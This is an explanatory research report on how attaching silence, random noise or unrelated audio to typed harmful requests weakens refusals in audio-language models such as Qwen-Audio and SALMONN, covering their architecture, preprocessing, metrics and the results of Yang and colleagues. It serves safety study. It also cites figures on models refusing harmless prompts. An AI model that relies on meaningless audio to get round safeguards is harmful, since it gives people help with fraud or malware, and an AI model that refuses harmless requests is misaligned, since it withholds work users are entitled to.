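# Silent, noise and unrelated audio attached to typed harmful requests in audio-language models

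## How audio-language models are built and trained to refuse

An audio-language model is a language model that accepts sound as well as typed text. A user can speak to it, or attach a recording and type a question about it, and the model replies in words. Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, usually build an audio-language model by joining an audio component to an existing text model. That text model has often been trained to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or making illegal drugs.

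Yang, Qu and colleagues at Monash University (2024) found that irrelevant audio can affect whether a model refuses a typed harmful question. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, they sent harmful questions to four open models, first as text alone and then with a few seconds of silence or random noise attached. The audio changed the share of questions that drew a harmful answer, in one model by as much as 32.58 percentage points. A model sometimes answers a question it would otherwise refuse when silence is attached.

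### Encoder, projector and backbone

*A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the standard design into an audio encoder, a projector and a language model, here called the backbone.

The encoder is a neural network that turns a recording into a series of vectors, lists of numbers that each summarise a short stretch of sound. Qwen2-Audio, an open model from Alibaba that appears in much of this research, is a typical example. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a table of the sound's energy in each of 128 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. The encoder, which started from the weights of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper-large-v3, processes that table, and a further layer reduces the number of vectors. Each remaining vector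 covers about 40 milliseconds, so ten seconds of sound yield roughly 250 vectors.

The backbone cannot use these vectors directly, because it learned to work with text. Typed text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model looks up a vector for each token in a table. The projector, usually a small network, maps the encoder's output into the same space as those text vectors. The results are the audio tokens. They sit in the backbone's input beside the text tokens, in one sequence, and the backbone processes the whole sequence together. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, write the probability of an answer $Y$ of $I$ tokens, given a clip $a$ and typed text $t$, as

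$$P(Y \mid a, t) = \prod_{i=1}^{I} P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, \tilde{e}_a, e_t)$$

Here $\tilde{e}_a$ stands for the audio tokens, $e_t$ for the text tokens and $y_{<i}$ for the part of the answer already written. The audio tokens appear in every factor, including the one for the first word of the answer, whether the clip contains a question, a barking dog or silence.

Designs differ in how many input tokens a clip takes up. SALMONN, a model from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, has two encoders, one for speech and one for other sounds. Its projector condenses each third of a second into a single audio token, so thirty seconds of sound become 88 tokens, compared with about 750 in Qwen2-Audio. In *SALMONN*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2023) kept both encoders and the backbone's weights unchanged and trained only the projector and a small set of add-on weights, about 0.24% of the whole model.

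### What safety training on text teaches

Safety training generally combines two methods, as Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate written examples, among them polite refusals of harmful requests. In preference training it learns which of two answers is better. One common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, and minimises

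$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{P(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes likelier relative to the rejected one, compared with where the model started.

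In preference training, what the model learns depends on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) used 10,000 harmful prompts, each with a refusal as the preferred answer and a harmful completion as the rejected one. One version of the dataset also included harmless prompts, for which it preferred a helpful answer to a refusal. These reversed pairs are meant to prevent over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, one model refused 40.5% of harmless prompts after supervised fine-tuning alone. Adding direct preference optimization (DPO) reduced this to 11.0%. The model still refused every harmful prompt, but its refusals became less fluent.

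This training teaches a model to answer some requests and refuse others. OpenAI has since partly moved away from this approach. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training for GPT-5 based on the safety and helpfulness of the answer itself, which allows a partial, high-level reply. The experiments with silent clips concern older open models, for which it still makes sense to classify outcomes as refusal or compliance.

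Whether a language model refuses a request depends heavily on how its answer begins. Qi and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when they made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". When they compared the two versions token by token on harmful answers, the predictions differed most over the first few tokens. In an audio-language model, the predictions at the start of the answer also depend on the audio tokens.

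### Why text training gives no guarantee for audio

A trained model is most reliable on inputs that resemble its training examples. Inputs that differ from those examples are called "out of distribution". Training did not test or correct the model's behaviour on these inputs. The model may still behave correctly if what it learned carries over, but it may also fail.

Safety training is particularly prone to this problem because it covers far fewer kinds of input than the rest of a model's training. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "mismatched generalization" for cases where an input lies outside the safety data but within the model's abilities, so the model can answer the request but its refusal training does not carry over. The paper is about text models, but a typed request accompanied by audio tokens fits the description, because the backbone's text safety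 training contained no audio tokens. Later training on audio taught the model to use these tokens, but that does not by itself teach it to refuse harmful requests that come with them.

Published accounts suggest that audio training did little to teach the models to refuse. SALMONN's main instruction-training stage used about 4,400 hours of audio and 2.3 million examples. Tang and colleagues list tasks such as transcription, translation, captioning and emotion recognition, but no refusals. Qwen2-Audio went through both supervised fine-tuning and DPO with audio in the input. Chu and colleagues say that DPO improved factuality and adherence to desired behaviour, but they describe no safety data in either stage. Yang, Qu and colleagues, in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection* (2025), still found no safety dataset suited to the ways audio-language models take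 input, so they made their own by converting text questions to speech.

The models still have some protection once sound is present. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026), in *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, argue that refusal of spoken requests comes from text safety training and was never reinforced with audio safety data. Even so, before any further training, the three models they tested gave harmful answers only 0.19% to 7.69% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests read aloud. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found that refusal rates varied much more. In their baseline test, Qwen2.5-Omni refused all the harmful spoken prompts, Voxtral-Mini refused 60%, and LLaMA-Omni refused almost none.

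Foo and Lee also give direct evidence that refusal is inherited from the backbone. In Qwen2.5-Omni, they found a pattern of activity in the backbone that the model's tendency to refuse depends on. They identified the pattern by running text through the backbone alone, yet removing it weakened the tendency to refuse spoken requests almost exactly as much as removing a pattern found with audio. Comparable changes at the projector had almost no effect. The experiment shows what refusal depends on but, as Foo and Lee note, not where the model computes it.

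To inherit refusal behavior, an audio-language model also needs a backbone that has it. SALMONN's backbone is Vicuna, which Yang and colleagues do not count as a safety-aligned model. Its 7-billion-parameter version gave at least one harmful answer to 68.19% of their typed questions when they asked each one five times. Chu and colleagues name Qwen-7B as Qwen2-Audio's backbone but do not specify whether they started from its safety-trained chat version, which Yang and colleagues use for comparison.

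### Spoken requests, typed requests and empty clips

Harmful requests can reach an audio-language model in several ways, but research on audio safety has mostly studied spoken ones. The model has to work out the words of a spoken request from the audio tokens before it can refuse or comply. It might therefore give a harmful answer because it failed to recognise the danger in speech, or a harmless one because it didn't understand the speaker.

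Yang and colleagues' spoken tests paired each recording with a typed instruction asking for detailed steps, which complicates the comparison with typed requests. In five attempts per question, Qwen2-Audio gave at least one harmful answer to 20.95% of the questions when they were typed alone and 56.67% when they were spoken. Typing the questions inside a similar instruction, with no audio, raised the typed figure to 28.48%, so the instruction probably accounts for some of the difference. Speech also doesn't always lead to more harmful responses than text. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) found that Microsoft's Phi4 gave more toxic responses to spoken prompts and Qwen2 to typed ones, although the differences were small.

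This report covers a narrower case, in which the harmful request is typed and the attached clip has no meaning. In the text-only baseline, the same model receives the same typed request without a clip. Because the request is typed and worded identically in both conditions, any difference between them beyond random sampling variation comes from attaching the clip, not from speech recognition or wording.

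The clip has to be meaningless for this to work as a test of safety, because a meaningful sound can be a good reason to answer differently. For example, *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test set for over-refusal, includes speech that sounds harmful on its own but is innocent given the background noise of an emergency response, so a model would be wrong to ignore that noise. Four seconds of silence adds no such context, so a request for malware is just as harmful with the silence attached.

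### Counting harmful answers

The usual measure in this literature is the attack success rate (ASR). In audio research, ASR also stands for automatic speech recognition, and Chu and colleagues use it that way, but here it always means attack success rate. The word "attack" is a little strong for a silent clip, since nobody designed it to defeat a model's safeguards.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can meet a refusal four times and a harmful answer the fifth. Researchers therefore ask each question several times and report two figures:

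- The per-attempt rate (ASR-a) is the number of harmful answers divided by the number of all answers.
- The per-question rate (ASR-q) is the number of questions with at least one harmful answer divided by the number of questions.

Suppose a researcher asks ten questions five times each. One question gets four harmful answers, another gets one, and the other eight get none. The per-attempt rate is 5 out of 50, or 10%. The per-question rate, which counts questions that got at least one harmful answer, is 2 out of 10, or 20%. If the five harmful answers had come from five different questions, the per-attempt rate would still be 10%, but the per-question rate would be 50%. The per-question rate is much more sensitive to occasional harmful answers spread over many questions. It also rises with the number of attempts, so per-question rates from studies with different numbers of attempts are not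 comparable.

Yang and colleagues asked each of 350 questions five times, for 1,750 answers per run, and averaged the results of three runs. With plain typed questions, 6.59% of Qwen2-Audio's answers were harmful (the per-attempt rate), and 20.95% of questions drew at least one harmful answer (the per-question rate given above). If every question had carried the same 6.59% risk on each attempt, about 29% of questions would have drawn at least one. The observed rate is lower, which implies that the harmful answers cluster on certain questions.

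Because there are so many answers to label, researchers use an automated judge. Yang and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Such judges need a rule for what counts as harmful. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) gives a rule, written for a different judge, that counts an answer as a violation if it supplies concrete steps, code or other usable guidance, and as safe if it refuses or discusses the topic only in general terms.

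Llama Guard 3's labels match human labels fairly well. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a Cohen's kappa of 0.747 on text models, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They warn that Llama Guard 3 sometimes marks harmless answers as harmful, which may make the reported rates slightly too high.

An attack success rate does not directly measure refusals, since an answer can also be harmless because it is irrelevant or makes no sense. Yang and colleagues think SALMONN had lower per-question attack success rates than its backbone because it gave many irrelevant replies. Lin and colleagues measure refusal separately, by searching each answer for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". This method can count a compliant answer as a refusal, because their list also includes the word "avoid", which can easily appear in such an answer.

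## What a silent or noise clip becomes inside the model

An audio-language model processes a silent clip in the same way as a recording of speech. Qwen2-Audio and SALMONN both use an encoder from Whisper. Whisper's preprocessing code, which converts audio to a spectrogram, is public, so anyone can work out exactly what this first step does to silence.

### The spectrogram of a silent clip

A digital recording is a list of samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. The Whisper code that OpenAI (2022) released converts every recording to a single channel with 16,000 samples per second and scales the samples to lie between -1 and 1. Audio engineers call these limits full scale. In two seconds of digital silence, all 32,000 samples are exactly zero.

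The code then computes the spectrogram from overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds. The 2022 version has 80 frequency bands, fewer than Qwen2-Audio's 128. Each cell of the resulting table holds an energy $m$, which the code transforms in four steps:

1. It raises any energy below $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-10}$, because zero has no logarithm.
2. It takes the base-10 logarithm.
3. It finds the highest value in the table, $L_{\max}$, and raises any value below $L_{\max} - 8$ to that level.
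4. It adds 4 and divides by 4.

The final value $s$ is therefore

$$s = \frac{\max\left(\log_{10}\max(m, 10^{-10}),\; L_{\max} - 8\right) + 4}{4}$$

For digital silence, every energy is zero. The first step sets each cell to $10^{-10}$, and the second converts that to -10. The table's maximum is then also -10, so the third step changes nothing, and the fourth gives (-10 + 4)/4 = -1.5 in every cell. Hugging Face's *feature_extraction_whisper.py* (2022), a version of this preprocessing for a widely used software library, uses the same floor and scaling and gives the same result.

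An ordinary recording does not produce such a table, even in the pauses, because no cell can fall below $L_{\max} - 8$, which depends on the loudest moment in the recording. The lowest possible final value is -1.0 if $L_{\max}$ is 0, and -0.75 if $L_{\max}$ is 1. A recording can reach -1.5 only if its $L_{\max}$ is -2 or less, and even a steady tone at 2% of full scale has a higher $L_{\max}$ than that.

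A microphone in a quiet room picks up some hiss, so it would not produce the table either. The code reads 16-bit audio, in which the smallest step away from zero is 1/32,768 of full scale. Even if the hiss moved each sample only one step above or below zero at random, the values would be around -1.1. Uniform values of -1.5 usually mean that software wrote the zeros, as when a researcher generates a silent clip or an application sends a muted channel.

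Whisper regularly processes zeros, because it works on 30-second stretches of sound and its code pads shorter recordings with zeros. The code adds this padding before it computes the spectrogram, so the third step raises the padded part to 8 below the recording's loudest cell. The encoder therefore usually receives zeros that follow some sound, whereas an all-zero clip contains none. OpenAI also lists voice activity detection, the task of telling whether anyone is speaking, among Whisper's training tasks, so the training data probably included some silent stretches. Silence is an unusual input for the encoder, though perhaps not a new one. It still gives the encoder something to process, unlike the text-only condition.

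### Noise at different levels

Experiments with "noise" have used very different sounds. Yang and colleagues used two kinds and generated a new clip for each question. They drew the samples for the first kind from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same mean and variance as their recordings of spoken questions, so the noise was about as loud as the speech but lacked its pauses and pattern of frequencies. They drew the samples for the second from a standard Gaussian, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

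In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) studied how irrelevant audio affects answers to harmless reasoning questions. Their main noise condition was five seconds of Gaussian noise at -40 dBFS (decibels relative to full scale), and they also tried -60 and -20 dBFS. A level of $d$ dBFS corresponds to an amplitude of $10^{d/20}$ times full scale, so -40 dBFS is 1% of full scale.

The usual measure of a noise signal's size is its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared sample. Standard Gaussian noise has an RMS of 1, which is full scale. Li and colleagues do not specify whether their levels are RMS values. If they are, Yang and colleagues' standard Gaussian noise has 100 times the amplitude of noise at -40 dBFS and 10,000 times the energy.

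About 32% of the samples in standard Gaussian noise lie beyond full scale. A 16-bit audio file cannot hold such values, so saving the clip in that format would cut them off at the limit and reduce the RMS to about 0.72. Passing the numbers directly to the model would preserve them. Yang and colleagues do not say which they did, but cutting off the samples would lower the spectrogram values by only about 0.07.

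The spectrogram formula also shows how far apart these clips are by the time they reach the encoder. After Whisper's windowing and band filters, Gaussian noise with an RMS of $\sigma$ has an average energy of about $3.75\sigma^2$ per cell, so the final values centre on roughly

$$s \approx 1.14 + 0.5\log_{10}\sigma$$

| Clip | RMS | Typical value in the spectrogram |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian noise | 1 | 1.1 |
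| Noise at -20 dBFS | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Noise at -40 dBFS | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Noise at -60 dBFS | 0.001 | -0.4 |
| Faintest 16-bit hiss | 0.00003 | -1.1 |
| Digital silence | 0 | -1.5 |

Yang and colleagues' standard noise and Li and colleagues' main noise condition differ by about 1 throughout the table, a large gap given that the values within a single recording can span at most 2. A finding about noise from one study may therefore not hold for the noise in another. Faint noise at -60 dBFS is closer to noise at -20 dBFS, which has 100 times its amplitude, than to digital silence.

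### From spectrogram to audio tokens

Whisper's encoder turns the spectrogram into 50 vectors per second, and these are not zero even when the clip is silent. A silent clip's spectrogram holds -1.5 everywhere, and the encoder's layers add learned constants, so even a spectrogram of zeros would produce nonzero output. The encoder also adds information about each vector's position in time, so the vectors for a uniform clip still differ from one another. Setting the encoder's output to zero is therefore a different intervention from giving it a silent clip.

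Qwen2-Audio then merges neighbouring vectors in pairs, which leaves 25 per second. The number it passes on appears to depend on the clip's length without padding. vLLM's *qwen2 audio* module, which runs the model, calculates the number of output vectors from a mask that marks which spectrogram columns to count as audio.

Once padded with zeros to 30 seconds, a 2-second silent clip and a 14-second one have identical spectrograms, with -1.5 in every cell. They differ only in how much of the spectrogram the model treats as audio. So if a longer silence affects the model's answers more, the cause must be the number of positions it takes up. With random noise, a longer clip also contains more random values, so length and content change together.

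SALMONN has two encoders. The speech encoder comes from Whisper-large-v2, and the encoder for other sounds, BEATs, was trained to predict masked parts of recordings. Each produces 50 vectors per second, and SALMONN joins the two vectors for each moment. The value of -1.5 applies only to the Whisper encoder.

Tang and colleagues use a windowed Q-Former as the projector, which divides the joined vectors into windows of 17. For each window, it uses a learned vector called a query to score how relevant each of the 17 vectors is, then takes an average weighted by relevance. Further layers turn this average into one audio token. The weights always add up to 1, so they cannot all be zero, and a window of silence produces a token just as a window of speech does.

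The table shows how many tokens clips of different lengths produce. The SALMONN figures are approximations calculated from the window size, and they assume that the software does not first extend the Whisper vectors to 30 seconds. If it did, every clip would produce 88 tokens.

| Clip length | Samples | Spectrogram columns | Qwen2-Audio tokens | SALMONN tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 32,000 | 200 | 50 | 6 |
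| 5 seconds | 80,000 | 500 | 125 | 15 |
| 10 seconds | 160,000 | 1,000 | 250 | 29 |
| 14 seconds | 224,000 | 1,400 | 350 | 41 |
| 30 seconds | 480,000 | 3,000 | 750 | 88 |

Yang and colleagues used clips of 2 to 14 seconds. The typed harmful questions they print as examples are 6 to 12 words long, or fewer than 20 tokens each. In Qwen2-Audio, the shortest clip takes up more than twice as many positions as the question. The longest takes up at least 17 times as many, so about 95% of the question and that clip together is audio. In SALMONN, by the figures in the table, a 2-second clip takes up fewer positions than most of the questions.

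These token counts do not measure how much a clip influences the answer, because the backbone learns how much weight to give each token when it computes the next one. It could give 350 silent tokens very little weight, but it would have to learn to do this, and neither model's published training tasks include answering a typed question while ignoring an irrelevant clip.

### Markers and position

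The audio tokens enter the backbone surrounded by text from a chat template, a short script that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. One example is mclemcrew's *Qwen-Audio-Mix-Instruct / chat_template.json*, which appears to belong to a model derived from Qwen2-Audio. Where a message contains a clip, this template writes the label "Audio 1:", a start-of-audio marker, a placeholder for the audio tokens and an end-of-audio marker. It writes none of these if the message contains only text. SALMONN also separates audio from text, using a delimiter.

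With a template like this, a prompt with a silent clip contains a label and two markers that the text-only prompt lacks, as well as the audio tokens. The label indicates in words that audio is present, which could account for some of the clip's effect regardless of what the audio tokens contain. Researchers could test this by sending the label and markers with no audio tokens between them.

The clip's position in the message also matters, because the backbone's internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A clip placed before the harmful question can affect how the backbone represents every word of the question, while one placed after it can affect only what follows, including the answer. Placing the clip first also moves the question later in the sequence, by 50 to 350 positions in Qwen2-Audio.

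### What the backbone has learned to do with audio

Audio tokens can also influence an answer because of the tasks on which the model trained. Tang and colleagues found that after its first two training stages, SALMONN sometimes ignored the typed instruction and gave an irrelevant answer, as if someone had asked it to transcribe the recording. They call this task over-fitting, and explain it with Bayes' rule. For a clip $X$, a typed instruction $I$ and an answer $Y$,

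$$P(Y \mid X, I) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\,P(I \mid Y, X)}{P(I \mid X)}$$

The first factor, $P(Y \mid X)$, is the probability of an answer given only the clip. Many of SALMONN's training answers were transcripts or short descriptions of sounds, so this factor favours such answers even when the instruction asks for something else. Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by briefly training the model, in a third stage, on twelve stories based on audio clips, which taught it to give longer and more varied answers.

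A silent clip has nothing to transcribe, but it might still make the model more likely to answer with a transcript or a description of the audio. If so, it could make a refusal less likely without making a harmful answer more likely, because the model might respond to the clip instead of the typed request.

Chu and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio for both voice chat, in which the user speaks to the model, and audio analysis, in which the user asks about a recording by voice or in writing. No system prompt, or standing instruction, specifies which use applies, so the model has to determine from the input whether a clip contains a spoken command. When a user types a question and attaches silence, the model may therefore still process the clip as if it could contain an instruction.

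### Phantom speech

Speech-recognition systems sometimes transcribe words that nobody spoke, an error known as hallucination. OpenAI warns that Whisper's transcripts may include such text, and suggests that this happens because Whisper both transcribes the audio and predicts the next word from its general knowledge of language. A clip without speech contains nothing to transcribe, so any words must come from the prediction. OpenAI's *Pull requests* page for Whisper lists a proposed fix, from early 2024, to a setting named "hallucination_silence_threshold".

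An observation from the 7-billion-parameter SALMONN suggests that silence can produce such a word. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) recorded how Whisper transcribed the clips they gave the model. They started one clip as pure silence and altered it over 1,000 rounds, and Whisper transcribed it as "you" throughout.

A meaningless clip might therefore reach the backbone as if it contained speech, such as a stray "you" alongside the typed question. Whisper's transcripts are weak evidence for this, however, because SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio use only Whisper's encoder, which turns audio into vectors. They leave out the decoder, which writes the words and performs the next-word prediction that OpenAI blames for hallucination. They also lack one of Whisper's safeguards, a field in its decoding code for the probability that a recording contains nothing to transcribe.

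The backbone could make the same mistake. It is a much larger language model than Whisper's decoder, and its audio training taught it to find words in the encoder's vectors. But those vectors may well indicate that nobody is speaking, since Whisper's training included voice activity detection, and in SALMONN the BEATs encoder provides a second description of the sound. Asking the audio-language model to transcribe its silent clips would test this more directly than running Whisper on them. Even if the model transcribed words that weren't there, that would not by itself explain the change in refusals, because the word "you" does not make a harmful question less harmful.

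## Experiments that attach silence or noise to typed harmful requests

The most direct evidence on meaningless clips is still the experiment by Yang and colleagues on four open models. They released the work as a preprint in 2024 and published it in April 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, the conference of the Nations of the Americas Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their paper also covers a fifth model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but they did not include it in this experiment.

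### Questions, models and clips

The questions come from FigStep, a set of 500 that Gong and colleagues wrote in 2023 to test vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Yang and colleagues used the 350 that fall under seven topics: illegal activities, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud, pornography and invasion of privacy. They left out legal, medical and financial advice. A model that answers one of the medical questions, whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumour, may give bad advice but does not help anyone commit a crime.

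Some of the remaining questions are milder, such as how to create a fake online identity or how to produce adult content commercially, which is legal in many countries. A model may answer a few of these even when its safety training works as intended. They raise the rate of harmful answers with or without an audio clip, so they matter less when comparing the two conditions.

The four models are the chat versions of Qwen-Audio and its successor Qwen2-Audio, and the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of SALMONN. All four date from 2023 or 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no harmful answers to the same questions as text alone, and the experiment does not show whether adding a silent clip would have changed that.

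Each model answered every question in 22 conditions. One used text only, and the other 21 added a clip of silence, noise matched to the statistics of recorded speech, or standard Gaussian noise, at one of seven lengths from 2 to 14 seconds in two-second steps. The text in all 22 conditions was the question alone, without the instruction that accompanied the spoken requests.

Each question had its own randomly generated noise clip, so a result for noise averages over 350 different clips and does not depend on one unusual sequence of random numbers. Silence of a given length is always the same clip.

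Yang and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to 1.0. At this setting, the model picks each word with the probability it computed. Lower settings favour the most likely words, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. A model that refuses a request about 95% of the time at 1.0 and gives a harmful answer the other 5% might never give the harmful answer at zero.

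Five attempts per question and three runs produced 5,250 answers per condition, or about 110,000 per model across the conditions with a clip attached. That was too many for people to read, so Llama Guard 3 labelled them. Yang and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.801 between Llama Guard 3 and human judges on answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, in addition to the agreement figure for text models given earlier. Neither figure was measured on the four open models' answers to requests with noise attached, and those answers may be stranger and harder to label.

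### Results for each model

Noise had a marked effect on all four models, but silence had a marked effect only on the two Qwen models. The table lists these results alongside each model's text-only rates.

| Model | Per-question rate, text only | Per-attempt rate, text only | Effect of silence | Effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 19.71% | 7.47% | Marked | Marked |
| Qwen2-Audio | 20.95% | 6.59% | Marked | Marked |
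| SALMONN-7B | 32.76% | 24.00% | Slight | High rate at all lengths |
| SALMONN-13B | 45.43% | 38.86% | Slight | High rate at all lengths |

Yang and colleagues plot the per-question rate for each clip length, but in their discussion they give a number only for Qwen-Audio's largest change. They discuss the two kinds of noise together and describe no difference between them, although the standard noise is much louder.

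Noise changed SALMONN's answers more than silence did, although silent and noise clips of the same length produce the same number of audio tokens, with the same delimiter between audio and text. The mere presence of a clip therefore can't explain the difference. The noise itself must matter, presumably because the encoders and the projector turn it into audio tokens that affect the backbone differently than silence does.

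The same argument does not apply to the Qwen models, because silence affected them too. The cause could be anything that accompanies a clip, such as the extra positions in the input, the markers around the audio, or the vectors the encoder produces for silence. The experiment has no condition that separates these possibilities.

SALMONN also gave harmful answers to text-only requests much more often than the Qwen models did, so the Qwen models had more refusals to lose. In the tests with spoken requests, SALMONN-7B's harmless answers were often off-topic replies rather than refusals, and they mostly opened with the same words as its harmful answers. Qwen2-Audio usually opened its harmless answers with phrases such as "I'm sorry". If attaching noise raises the rate of harmful answers from SALMONN, that is therefore weaker evidence that the model stopped refusing than the same increase in Qwen2-Audio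 would be.

In a separate control, Gupta and colleagues selected hate-related prompts that SALMONN-7B declined without noise, then attached plain random noise to them. The model produced toxic output on 8% of these prompts. Because of how the prompts were selected, noise could only raise the rate of toxic output.

### What the 32.58% figure means

Yang and colleagues report that non-speech clips caused "an up-to 32.58% of variation" in Qwen-Audio's per-question rate, compared with text alone. This wording can be read in two ways that imply very different results.

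If the figure is in percentage points, the rate must have risen from 19.71% to 52.29%, because a fall of that size would put it below zero. If the figure is a relative change, the rate changed by about a third, either rising to 26.13% or falling to 13.29%.

Another number in the same list of findings shows that Yang and colleagues use the percent sign for differences in percentage points. They report an average "safety drop" of 45.15% for the two Qwen models compared with the backbone. The two models' per-question rates on spoken questions are 77.24% and 56.67%, an average of 66.96%, and the backbone's rate on the typed version is 21.81%. The difference is 45.15 percentage points, while the relative change would be 207%.

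The number of questions gives a stricter check. Across three runs of 350 questions, there are 1,050 cases in which a question either draws at least one harmful answer or doesn't, so any averaged per-question rate must be a whole number divided by 1,050. The text-only rate of 19.71% is 207 out of 1,050, and a rate of 52.29% is 549 out of 1,050. Subtracting the two rounded percentages gives exactly 32.58 percentage points.

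A relative change of 32.58% from 207 would not give a whole number. A rise would give 274.4 and a fall would give 139.6. The nearest whole numbers correspond to changes of 32.37% and 32.85%.

The figure is therefore a rise in percentage points. In an average run, Qwen-Audio gave at least one harmful answer to 69 of the 350 questions without a clip and to 183 with the clip that had the largest effect.

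This difference is the largest of 21 results for Qwen-Audio, so it overstates the effect of a typical clip, even on that model. But it is much too large to be due to chance, because with this many questions and runs, random variation in the answers would usually change it by less than 2 percentage points.

The paper gives only per-question rates for this experiment. These set a lower limit on the per-attempt rate, because a question counts only if at least one of five attempts drew a harmful answer. If 52.29% of questions count, at least 10.46% of all answers were harmful, compared with 7.47% for text alone. The true figure could be much higher, and the difference matters for judging whether the model refused less or only became less consistent.

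Yang and colleagues also tested Qwen-Audio without audio, typing the questions inside an instruction that asked for detailed steps, and the per-question rate was 44.00%. When they converted the questions to speech and typed the instruction, the rate was 77.24%. The most effective clip with no message therefore raised the rate more than adding the instruction to typed questions did, but less than combining spoken questions with the typed instruction.

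### Clip length

A 14-second clip produces about seven times as many audio tokens as a 2-second one. If the number of tokens determined the size of the effect, the rate of harmful answers should rise steadily with clip length. SALMONN-7B came closest to this pattern with silent clips, where its rate rose slightly as the clips grew to 10 seconds.

Noise affected SALMONN differently, with a high rate at every length. Two seconds of noise (about six tokens, by the earlier estimates) appear to have raised the rate more than 14 seconds of silence (about 41 tokens). For this model, then, the content of the clip matters much more than its length.

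For the Qwen models, Yang and colleagues describe an effect that fluctuated with clip length and showed no steady trend. They link this to the models' internal states, which jumped to a new region when a clip was added rather than moving gradually as it grew longer. A test with a single clip length could therefore easily miss the largest effect or hit it by chance.

Clip length had a clearer effect in the experiments by Li and colleagues, who attached clips to harmless reasoning questions. Longer silence disrupted the answers more, as did longer or louder noise. The disruption was especially strong at higher temperatures. Yang and colleagues tested only a temperature of 1.0, so the same clips may have smaller effects at the lower temperatures that some applications use.

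A clip could also make harmful answers less common, for example by leading the model to give an irrelevant reply. The term "variation" would include such decreases, but in their discussion Yang and colleagues do not identify any clip that brought a model below its text-only rate.

### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of this experiment on the audio-language models of 2025 and 2026. Several large safety tests cover those models, but most put the harmful request into speech. Those tests measure how well a model refuses spoken requests, but don't show whether meaningless audio changes its response to typed ones.

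Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026) use noise in *Omni-SafetyBench*, but it always accompanies a harmful spoken phrase. They converted 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, including text alone, images, video, speech, and speech with added noise. They tested eleven models, among them Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3 Pro. They cite Yang and colleagues' work as an example of noise weakening a model's defences, but they adjusted their own noise level until speech-recognition software could transcribe every clip correctly.

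Some of their results suggest that noise may still matter in newer models. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, noisy speech with typed text was the most dangerous of all 24 forms, drawing harmful answers to 50.83% of the inputs the model understood. The average for all forms that combined text with one other kind of input was 25.63%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 16.83% and 9.34%. But those averages include images and video, so they do not isolate the effect of the noise. That would require comparing each noisy clip with a clean version of the same speech.

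*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied voices and background sounds. Leading models refused the spoken requests about as often as the typed ones. This is an improvement on the four models that Yang and colleagues tested, which all gave more harmful answers to spoken questions than to the same questions typed alone. Every audio version in *VoxSafeBench* contained the request itself, so the results do not show that the newer models would ignore a meaningless clip.

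*AHELM* (2025), a broad evaluation of audio-language models, used spoken prompts that other researchers had written to get past GPT-4o's safeguards. Two versions of GPT-4o Audio refused 97.8% and 99.4% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 53.3% and Qwen2.5-Omni 51.1%. OpenAI may have trained its models against these prompts after their publication, as *AHELM* notes, so their high refusal rates may not reflect how GPT-4o Audio handles unfamiliar audio.

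Two studies discussed earlier tested other recent models, but they also did not use a meaningless clip. Foo and Lee measured how often Voxtral-Mini, Qwen2.5-Omni and three other models refused spoken requests. The three other models refused between 68% and 87% of them. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* compared typed and spoken requests in Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal.

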